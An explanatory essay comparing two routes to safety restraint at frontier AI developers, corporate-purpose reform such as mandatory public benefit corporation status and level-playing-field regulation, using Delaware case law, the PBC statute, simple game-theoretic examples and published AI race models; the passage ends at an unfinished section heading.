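# Industry-wide rules or new corporate duties: two routes to restraint at AI companies

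## Two accounts of what stops AI firms from holding back

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sell products whose risks fall partly on people outside the company. Lawyers, economists and legislators disagree about how to make these companies more careful. The disagreement matters most for frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. One explanation for a lack of care is that company law obliges directors to put shareholders' profit first. Another is that any company that slows down by itself loses out to its competitors. People who accept the first explanation tend to want new purposes and duties for companies, while those who accept the second tend to want rules that bind every developer at once.

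Suppose a developer has finished training a model, and its safety staff ask for three more months of testing before release. Investors who valued the company on this year's sales would have to wait longer for that revenue. Customers waiting for the model might sign with a competitor. Employees who hold shares would worry about the price, and some would consider other job offers. Shareholders' lawyers could argue that the board was giving away their clients' money. Rivals would benefit because they could release their own models during the delay.

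The safety staff want restraint, meaning that a developer gives up profit or speed for safety by delaying a release, halting training or spending more on safeguards than is profitable. Restraint is hard to get because much of its benefit goes to outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery, a specialist court for company disputes, defined an externality as an effect of an activity "not reflected in the cost of the activity". A factory that switches to a cheaper, dirtier process keeps all of the extra profit, while the surrounding community bears most of the pollution. Similarly, when a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital pays for most of the damage. The case was brought by a Meta shareholder, who alleged that the company had put engagement ahead of users' safety, and contrasted the $5 billion of safety spending that its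 board cited with the $44 billion the company spent on buying back shares in 2021. The judge, Vice Chancellor Laster, dismissed the suit on legal grounds, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

A developer may face several limits on its restraint at once. The binding constraint is the one that currently decides how much restraint the company shows, so loosening any other changes nothing. A board that fears only a shareholder lawsuit will wait the three months once the law allows it, but new legal duties may not change the decision of a board that fears a rival's launch.

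### The legal account

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Under the doctrine of shareholder primacy, they must act for the benefit of shareholders. The classic statement of the doctrine comes from a lawsuit against the Ford Motor Company. In 1916 the company had a surplus of almost $112 million, and Henry Ford, who dominated its board, decided to pay no special dividends for the time being. He wanted to build a smelter, roughly double the plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The price cut meant giving up at least $48 million in a year on the cars that the existing plant could make. The Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders, sued. Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

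In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Justice Ostrander wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". He added that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end. The court ordered a large dividend.

The same judges refused to stop the factory expansion and left the price cut alone, even though both would reduce profits in the short run, so the ruling may be less of an obstacle than it sounds for a board that wants to wait three months. "The judges are not business experts," Ostrander wrote, and he accepted that companies must often plan for a long future. Rhee (2023) calls the famous line about profit a gratuitous remark. The line has even less authority outside Michigan, including in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

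Delaware's own courts came closest to the Michigan doctrine in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The classified-advertising site craigslist gave most of its listings away, and its controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. eBay had bought 28.4 percent of the company in 2004 and later began to compete with it. In 2008 the two men responded with three measures:

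- They staggered the elections to the board, so that eBay could no longer choose a director by itself.
- They issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's holding to 24.9 percent, just under the 25 percent needed to fill one of three seats.
- They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", a device that makes buying a large block of shares ruinously expensive. It effectively prevented eBay from selling its stake whole.

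Newmark and Buckmaster defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The chancellor wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities. But because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, he reasoned, they had to promote the company's value for all its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the rights plan and the share issue. He let the staggered board stand, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

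The ruling is narrower than the quotation. The chancellor found that the two men had really acted to punish eBay, and that they had failed to prove craigslist had a distinctive culture to protect. He did not order craigslist to charge for advertisements, and he observed that the two men could keep the free listings as long as they kept their majority. For an AI developer, the case is a warning against openly rejecting shareholder wealth as a goal while using the company's powers to disadvantage another shareholder. It gives little help to an investor who only wants a model released sooner.

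### What the business judgment rule allows

Courts would review most safety decisions, if they reviewed them at all, under the business judgment rule, which means they do not second-guess directors who decide in good faith, with care and without a conflict of interest. Even in *eBay*, the chancellor said that judges applying the rule will not question a rational view that charity, higher wages or a particular corporate culture ultimately promotes stockholder value. Companies already defend their donations this way. Temple Law School's *The Purpose of a Corporation* explains that gifts improve a firm's image and win goodwill from consumers.

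A board can easily justify a three-month delay this way, by recording that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, drive customers away and invite harsh regulation. Laster accepted this kind of reasoning in *McRitchie*, writing that directors who turn their company into a pariah by harming the wider economy cannot create durable value for its owners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) criticises his opinion for focusing too much on the single firm, and argues that a board may avoid externalities, including ones that mostly affect shareholders as owners of other companies. But Laster and the post agree that directors have no duty to weigh harm to investors' other holdings, which the shareholder in *McRitchie* wanted to make Meta's directors do. Delaware law allows a board to show restraint but does not require it.

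Laster explains how the law can tell directors to serve stockholders and then let them do nearly anything. The standard of conduct describes what directors ought to do, while the standard of review is the test a judge applies afterwards. Directors ought to seek value for the company's stockholders, but a judge reviewing an ordinary decision essentially requires only a rational link between the decision and that value. The gap between the two standards leaves a difficult case, in which the three months would protect only outsiders and no lawsuit, scandal or lost customer would ever make the developer bear the harm. A director who said so candidly would be in Henry Ford's position. A less candid director would probably win in court, but a conscientious one might still feel bound to release the model. The legal account has most force in such cases, so its importance depends on how often safety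 and long-run profit conflict.

The protection also narrows in some situations:

- **Conflicts of interest.** When directors or a controlling shareholder stand on both sides of a transaction, they may have to prove that it was entirely fair.
- **Takeover defences.** A board that resists a bidder must show that it reasonably perceived a threat and responded in proportion. Newmark and Buckmaster failed this test.
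- **Sale of the company.** Under the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon* decision of 1986, directors who put a company up for sale must seek the highest value for its shareholders.
- **Breaking the law.** Directors who knowingly violate a statute to make more money breach their duty of loyalty, however profitable the violation.

The rule about sales could matter a great deal to a struggling AI developer. If the company put itself up for a cash sale, an ordinary board could not easily accept a lower bid in return for a promise of more careful testing. A controlling owner has more freedom to refuse the highest bid. CLS Blue Sky Blog cites *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), in which the Carroll family had offered to buy out the other shareholders of Katy Industries at $25.75 a share. When outsiders offered $27.80, the family withdrew its proposal, and the court refused to force the board to help the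 outsiders overcome the family's opposition.

### The market account

Even if no shareholder could sue, competitors would reach the developer's customers first during the three-month delay, its next round of fundraising would be harder, and its researchers could find work elsewhere within days. Outsiders may gain very little from the delay, because a rival can release an equally risky model in the same quarter. Each developer might prefer that all of them wait but still decline to wait alone.

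The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call one version of this pressure "amoral drift", meaning the tendency of the market to push a company away from the social aims of its owners or founders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how it happens. A bidder offers to buy a responsible company and run it less responsibly at a higher profit. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan, but one vote among millions will not decide the outcome, so the shareholder feels little responsibility and takes the money. Directors who want to keep their seats anticipate this and adopt the profitable, harmful strategy themselves. Hart and Zingales add that the drift occurs even without a bidder, because boards believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. A mistaken belief about the law can therefore have some of the effect that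 the legal account attributes to the law itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the chapter appeared, and they did not face hostile bidders. The chapter attributes the pressure on them to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and also control something essential to the company. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, then a nonprofit controlling a for-profit business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the conference slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), more than 700 employees revolted. Microsoft, which supplied money and computing power, offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. The employees had a lot to lose, since a share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

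This episode is a problem for the legal account, because the nonprofit board had no shareholders and no duty to increase profit, yet it could not enforce its decision. It is weaker evidence about product competition, since the dispute concerned a chief executive and not the release date of a model, and the chapter presents its reading as speculation. The episode does show that formal authority gives a board little power when staff can move together to a rich partner.

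Investors can also punish companies that fall behind. The chapter reports that Samsung, which had neither built strong AI of its own nor allied itself with a start-up, lost more than $120 billion in market value over fears that it was losing the race. A lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is closer to the three-month example. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, the suit alleges that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more time for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to launch before a competitor. If a court accepts that allegation, it will be direct evidence that competition cut safety work short, though it would not settle whether the executives could have waited without serious harm to the company.

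### The reform that each account supports

Those who blame the law favour corporate-purpose reform, which would change what a company is legally for, to whom its directors owe duties, or who may enforce those duties. A legislature could require every frontier developer to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those it affects and a stated public benefit. It could also give outsiders standing, the legal right to bring a claim. Leo Strine, then Chief Justice of Delaware, wrote in 2015 that anyone who wants company law to protect groups other than shareholders should give those groups rights they can enforce. Hart and Zingales give a reason to work inside the company, since governments cannot regulate every externality perfectly and some harms are cheaper to avoid than to clean up. Strine has since moved towards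 the reformers, arguing in 2021 that business elites use corporate power to weaken the political process that ought to restrain them. Laster objects that Delaware is one small state among fifty, and companies that disliked its new duties could incorporate elsewhere. A federal requirement would remove that option, at least within the United States.

Those who blame the market favour level-playing-field regulation, which imposes the same safety duties on all competing developers. If every developer must finish the same tests before release, a careful one no longer gives its rivals a three-month lead. The rules might require disclosure, set safety standards or make developers obtain a licence. Strine thought regulation of externalities "more effective and direct" than rewriting company law, and Laster called state corporate law the "wrong tool for the job". Corporate law would still give the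 rules some support, because a director who knowingly ignored a safety statute for profit would breach the duty of loyalty. But getting such a statute passed would be difficult. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock raise the same difficulty for the other camp, asking why people who cannot agree on a solution as voters would manage it as shareholders.

### The legal forms of five developers

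The five companies have chosen different corporate forms. The table shows them as of July 2026, drawing on *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* and a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| Developer | Legal form | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC since October 2025 | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26 percent |
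| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | A board on which the Long-Term Benefit Trust may come to elect three of five directors; a large enough majority of stockholders can change or dissolve the trust |
| Google | Ordinary for-profit company, owned by the listed company Alphabet | Alphabet's board and shareholders |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company, listed | Mark Zuckerberg, as controlling shareholder |
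| xAI | Ordinary for-profit company; a Nevada benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024 | Elon Musk, its founder |

So three of the five are ordinary companies, and the business judgment rule already gives their boards wide freedom to delay a model. PBC status makes that freedom explicit and adds a duty to balance competing interests, but *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that corporate form gives discretion without directing how anyone uses it. xAI was a PBC for about a year before it gave up that status.

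## How the binding constraint decides which reform works

A developer will not hold a model back for longer than the law allows, for longer than it can afford, or for longer than the people in charge want. Measured in weeks of extra testing before a release, that gives a simple formula:

*Restraint shown = the smallest of what the law permits, what the market lets the firm survive, and what its controllers want.*

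The controllers are whoever has the actual power to decide. In most companies that is the board, at Meta it is Mark Zuckerberg, and at OpenAI in November 2023 it turned out to include several hundred employees and Microsoft.

Suppose a developer may legally wait 10 weeks but can survive a wait of only 3 in its market, and its controllers would like to wait 6. It will wait 3 weeks. If a legislature rewrote company law so that the board could wait 20 weeks, the developer would still wait 3. But if a rule made its rivals test for longer, the developer might be able to survive a wait of 8 weeks. It would then wait 6, because the controllers' will would be the binding constraint, and stricter rules for rivals would not lengthen the wait any further.

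For another developer, the law limits a wait to 2 weeks, the market to 5 and its controllers to 6. The rule on rivals alone does not lengthen the wait, because the board still fears a shareholder lawsuit after 2 weeks. Removing the legal limit alone lengthens it to 5 weeks, the market's limit, and only both reforms together bring it to 6.

| Limits in weeks (law, market, controllers) | No reform | Law freed | Rule on rivals lifts the market limit to 8 | Both reforms |
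|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The numbers are hypothetical, but the rows match recognisable situations. Most release decisions in a Delaware company resemble the top row, since the business judgment rule protects a board that can link a delay to the company's long-run value. The bottom row is closer to a company that has put itself up for a cash sale, or to a board that wrongly believes it must maximise this year's profit. For a board with that mistaken belief, the cheapest reform is good legal advice.

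The market limit varies between companies. In *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition*, Mark Roe (2021) argues that competition determines how much social purpose a firm can afford. A firm with thin margins that takes on an expensive purpose must raise its prices or cut its services. If competitors make that impossible, it shrinks and has trouble raising capital. A firm with market power can pay for the purpose out of its excess profits and still prosper. Roe concedes that competition is rarely severe enough to put a firm out of business, so the market often makes a purpose increasingly expensive rather than impossible. He extends the argument to winner-take-all markets, where competition is fierce but the winner can afford more social purpose afterwards. By this reasoning, an AI developer with a comfortable lead might be able to wait 8 weeks without any regulation, while one that is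 spending investors' money to catch up might manage only 1 week.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on human players. Participants who lagged in the race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The players were individuals in a stylised game, not company boards, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

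The three limits also affect one another. Amoral drift, for example, can replace controllers who wanted 6 weeks with controllers who want 3. If a rule on rivals later gives the company more room, the new controllers won't want to use it.

### Laws that permit and laws that compel

A law that permits restraint, such as a statute telling directors that they may weigh public safety against profit, helps a board that wants to wait but is afraid to. It does nothing about a board that doesn't want to wait. A law that compels restraint, such as a statute requiring 5 weeks of testing for every model, applies even to controllers who would rather not test at all.

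A floor causes problems when it is higher than the market allows. Suppose the 5-week duty applies only to the developer whose market limit is 3 weeks. It can obey and lose customers and funding until it shrinks or a rival buys it. It can also disobey and hope nobody notices, move somewhere the duty does not apply, or stop building frontier models. In each case the public gets less safety than the statute was meant to provide, and less careful rivals pick up the customers.

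If a rule required the same 5 weeks of every competitor, the market limit would rise along with the floor, because no rival could win customers by releasing sooner. Roe similarly thinks that in competitive industries, pressure on companies to pursue expensive purposes must "resemble a tax, paid by all" to succeed. If the market limit rises to 8 weeks, the developer whose controllers want 6 will wait 6, and one with indifferent controllers will wait the required 5. The floor could still exceed the market limit if developers abroad escape the rule and take the business. If the limit were only 4 weeks, every company under the rule would face the same bad options as before.

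A compulsory rule also deals with the legal ceiling, since shareholders cannot require directors to pursue profits that they could earn only by breaking the law. A 5-week minimum for everyone would therefore move the developer with limits of 2, 5 and 6 weeks from 2 weeks to at least 5 without any change in company law.

Companies obey a minimum standard only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example from Indian data-protection law. A company that disobeys saves the 10 crore rupees (100 million) a year that compliance costs, but risks a fine of 250 crore and reputational damage worth another 100 crore. If there is a 15 percent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, disobeying has an expected cost of 52.5 crore, so the company complies. Complying is cheaper at any probability above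 about 3 percent. The paper concludes that the fines are already large enough and that compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect breaches.

The calculation could differ for a frontier developer, because waiting may cost far more than ordinary compliance. If obeying cost 60 crore in this example, disobeying would be cheaper even with the same fine and regulator.

### Two developers and a fine

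The market limit depends on what rivals do. In the game below, two firms each choose to restrain or race. The numbers are profits, with firm A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both restrained.

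Racing always earns a firm exactly 1 more than restraint, so an expected fine above 1 reverses the choice. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If it is 1.5, a firm facing a careful rival earns 2.5 by racing and 3 by restraint, and a firm facing a racer earns 0.5 by racing and 1 by restraint. Both firms therefore choose restraint, earn 3 each and pay no fine. A fine of 10 works if the regulator catches one racer in five, but fails if it catches one in twenty, because the expected fine is then 0.5. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives an example with repeated play, in which a graduated penalty for defecting turns the dilemma into a game that sustains cooperation.

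Since each firm earns 3 with the fine and 2 without it, selfish companies have a reason to ask for rules that bind them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They find that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that companies' calls for industry-wide rules need not be only "acts of public-minded restraint", because common rules relieve the pressure to cut safety.

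Suppose there is no fine, but A has a mission, and its controllers care enough about the public to count racing as a loss of 1.5. B's controllers care only about profit. A restrains and B races, so A earns 1 and B earns 4. A also becomes an attractive purchase, because a buyer who dropped the mission could earn 2 with the same company, an example of amoral drift.

If the controllers of both firms cared about the mission, both firms would show restraint and earn 3. The law cannot order people to care, but it can impose a duty to the public on both firms and let somebody sue over a breach. Without anyone able to sue, the expected damages are zero and both firms race. If the damages that each firm expects to pay for racing exceed 1, the duty changes their choices exactly as the fine does. Corporate-purpose reform then works like a mandate enforced by judges instead of a regulator. The remaining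 questions are who would enforce it better, how clearly a court could define a breach, and which companies the duty would reach.

All of this depends on the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases catastrophic risk, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose that when both firms race, the danger of disaster cuts each firm's expected payoff from 2 to 0.5. A firm whose rival races then does better to restrain itself, because it gets 1 instead of 0.5. Each firm would still prefer to be the only one racing, but racing is no longer always its best choice.

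Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. The firms can change speed at any time. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone, but lasting mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. At high risk, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

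This result leaves a role for corporate purpose that is missing from the simpler game. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own lost profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to slow down together if they also counted some of society's losses. But the disaster must threaten the firms themselves, because a developer has much less reason to slow down when the harm falls only on outsiders.

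### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can reduce safety even when a disaster would hurt every team. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

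A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × *e*, so the gain is εs*e*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, ε, multiplied by the 1/*n* chance that this team wins. Gain and cost balance at

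s = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams dislike each other's success only half as much, so that *e* is 0.5, both choose complete safety. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skipping precautions then gains a team less ground.

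In this example, the two-team risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if everyone's capability is public. With public information the leading team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead permits. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 over the runner-up gives a safety level of 0.3. The lead corresponds to the market limit in the three-limit formula. Adding teams raises the risk in most versions of the model, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

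The model assumes that the winner takes everything, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that all teams have the same level of enmity, *e*. Teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. The model leaves out regulators, shareholders, courts and customers, so it can work out what follows if the market account is right, but it cannot test that account against the legal one. Corporate purpose might enter through *e*, since controllers who care more about a good outcome than about winning have less enmity. However, because every team has the same *e*, the model does not show what happens to one well-meaning team among hostile rivals.

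Fudenberg and Koh instead find that an understanding to go slowly is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice* nobody can react, so knowing that the race is close can only tempt teams to cut corners. AI developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can react is more realistic.

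### One careful developer among three

In the two-firm game, if only one firm restrains itself, its rival's behaviour doesn't change. In a richer model the rival might slow down a little, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much. In that paper's model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, each spends half of its computing power on this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint profit, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent.

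When one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The 75 percent starting point is a judgment from a published scenario, and the model leaves out the money that labs earn from customers. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, so the 27 percent ratio is more useful than any of the levels.

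Models differ on whether rivals would follow a careful firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment by one firm should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step toward caution by speeding up if the commercial prize is small enough compared with the value a lab keeps even if it loses.

Gan's results are a reason not to read the three-limit formula too strictly. The labs in his model race partly to win the prize and partly because each considers only its own share of the danger it creates. Ending the competition for the prize would cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent. Keeping the competition but making every lab count the whole danger of its own research would cut it to 33 percent. Either change helps because the two forces multiply each other, whereas in the formula only the smallest limit matters. A duty to the public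 that actually governed every developer's decisions might therefore do some good even in a highly competitive market. Competition also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule when the danger is lower. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, its share drops from about 65 to 44 percent, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed.

### What each account predicts

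Nobody can observe the three limits directly, but each account implies something about how companies behave. Founders who already want restraint are more likely to choose a legal form that permits it, so a difference between PBCs and ordinary companies may reflect the founders rather than the law. Companies' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their conduct, because blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting they wanted the revenue. If a company had the legal freedom and the money to wait but still released early, that would be better evidence about its controllers than anything they said.

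| Observation | If the law binds | If the market binds | If the controllers' will binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company gains the legal freedom to put safety before profit | Restraint rises | Little changes | Little changes |
| Legally free companies compete with ordinary ones | The free companies hold back more | Both kinds behave alike | Differences follow the people in charge |
| A company loosens a safety policy | It cites lawsuits or duties to shareholders | It cites rivals | It calls the policy mistaken or unnecessary |
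| A company builds a long lead or earns high profits | Little changes | Restraint rises | Little changes |
| A safety rule begins to bind all rivals | Companies do what the rule requires | Some companies do more than the rule requires | Companies do what the rule requires |
| New people take control of a company | Little changes | Little changes | Restraint rises or falls with their views |
| Companies lobby legislators | They ask for protection from shareholder suits | They ask for rules that bind competitors | They resist binding rules |

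## Requiring frontier developers to be public benefit corporations

The simplest corporate-purpose reform would require every frontier developer to become a PBC. OpenAI and Anthropic are already PBCs under Delaware law, so the Delaware statute gives a good idea of what this requirement would change at Google, Meta and xAI.

### What the Delaware statute asks for

The Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations* has eight short sections, which apply only to companies that choose to be public benefit corporations (PBCs). In other respects a PBC is an ordinary Delaware corporation whose stockholders elect the board.

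The company first names at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. A benefit is a positive effect, or a "reduction of negative effects", on anyone other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Preventing AI accidents would count, but so would almost anything else. According to *AI Governance*, an article by the venture fund Variant, the egg producer Vital Farms lists six benefits, including "bringing joy to our customers".

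Directors must then balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects and the stated benefit. The statute does not rank the three or assign them weights. If safety staff asked for three more months of testing, a PBC board could agree for the public's sake or refuse for the investors' sake, and either decision could count as balancing.

The protection for directors weakens the duty further. A director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a standard very close to the business judgment rule. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Unless the charter says otherwise, an unconflicted director who fails to balance these interests properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. That last rule mostly affects damages, because Delaware lets companies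 excuse directors from paying them for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A stockholder who won such a case could usually get only an order telling the company to change course.

Directors owe no duty to members of the public under these provisions. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the directors for neglecting the stated benefit, even if the charter listed protecting hospitals as a benefit. Giving the hospital that right would require a further reform that imposed new duties on directors and let new plaintiffs sue.

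At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. Nobody outside the company has to check the statement, and the company doesn't have to publish it. OpenAI's restructuring agreements also require it to issue a public report every year, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

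Stockholders can sue to enforce the balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Stockholders of an ordinary corporation face no such minimum when they sue on its behalf, according to a casebook on the open platform H2O. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in April 2026, so stockholders would need about $17 billion in stock to sue. Microsoft or the OpenAI Foundation could sue alone. If OpenAI listed its shares, an investor with $2 million in stock could too.

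### What the 2020 amendments eased

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 and made it hard for existing companies to become one. The Delaware General Assembly's original act gave appraisal rights to stockholders who opposed a conversion, which let them have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out in cash. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on appraisal rights and special votes, and two-thirds of the stock then had to approve a conversion.

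The 2020 amendments removed both hurdles, so an ordinary majority is now enough. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025) says the change made conversion easier for publicly held companies, and that Delaware companies are increasingly converting both before and after they go public. But the amendments also removed the two-thirds vote required to leave the form. Letting companies leave easily makes sense when the status is voluntary, because they are more willing to try something they can undo, but a mandate would have to remove that option.

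The 2020 amendments also benefited directors. Protection against claims of disloyalty and bad faith now applies automatically, whereas companies previously had to write it into their charters. The ownership threshold used to cover only derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, but now covers any action to enforce the balancing requirement.

### Has a court ever enforced the duty?

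Variant claims that no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first public benefit corporation (PBC) statute. Legal scholarship is consistent with this claim. Weiss (2026) writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that nobody has reported a suit in Delaware to enforce a PBC's social mission, and Latsonas (2026) writes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have yet to define what balancing mission and profit requires. According to Variant, four of the publicly traded Delaware PBCs have faced stockholder suits, but none of the suits concerned that balance.

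Variant mentions one attempt, Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the mission was binding. The case was a poor test of the PBC statute anyway, because Musk's complaint was about promises OpenAI had made as a nonprofit, and its business did not become a PBC until October 2025.

There are no rulings on the duty, so the record does not show judges refusing to enforce it. Few people are allowed to sue, most of them are investors, and a successful suit brings a court order instead of money. With so many companies, the lack of cases is also hard to explain by good behaviour alone. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations in the United States from public records. More than 3,000 of them were in Colorado,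 although only about 1,000 of those were in good standing. Delaware publishes no list, so outsiders cannot count the companies that owe the duty there.

### Writing a mission that a court could test

Some of the difficulty comes from the wording of the missions. Anthropic's stated benefit is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. Suppose a developer with a similar mission releases a model about six weeks before an outside laboratory is due to finish testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. A stockholder with enough shares sues, and the directors reply that doctors and students benefit from early access and that a less careful rival would otherwise have taken the customers. The mission is worded too broadly for any fact to prove them wrong.

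Variant suggests missions that a court could measure, such as a promise to deploy frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. The table shows how three possible charter wordings would apply to the release on 1 March.

| Charter wording | What the judge would have to decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The company develops AI to benefit humanity | Could any sensible person think that early release benefits humanity? | Lawful |
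| The mission guides every safety decision | Did the board consider the mission? | Lawful, if the minutes record a discussion |
| No customer may use a model above a stated size until the named laboratory has delivered its biosecurity results | Had the results arrived by 1 March? | Breach |

The middle wording resembles a commitment by OpenAI, which said its PBC charter would require its mission to guide safety decisions. This goes further than the statute, which makes the mission only one of three things to balance. But a judge would still have to decide what the mission implies for a particular model, and the directors could reasonably argue either side.

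To bind the board, the charter has to state the promise as a flat prohibition. If the charter merely lists the biosecurity test among the developer's public benefits, the board may weigh the test against revenue and decide to release early. A prohibition might also avoid the 2 percent ownership threshold, which on a plain reading covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty. The holder of a single share could then ask a court to stop the release, although no court has ruled on the point.

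Precise charter wording also has drawbacks. A model might pass a test written five years earlier and still be dangerous in ways nobody foresaw when the founders wrote the charter. The named laboratory might close, or come to depend on the developer's fees. A ban on customer access would still let the developer use an untested model internally. The founders could let the board substitute a newer test, but that would give the directors back some of the discretion the wording was supposed to remove.

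Stockholders can also vote to remove the promise. Variant cites a 2024 study by the law professor Jens Dammann of all nineteen PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four required a supermajority to weaken their mission, though thirteen of the other fifteen required one to change other parts of their charters. Founders can make a promise harder to remove by giving a separate class of shares a veto, since Delaware law does not let a company take away a class's rights without its consent.

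### Who has proposed a mandate

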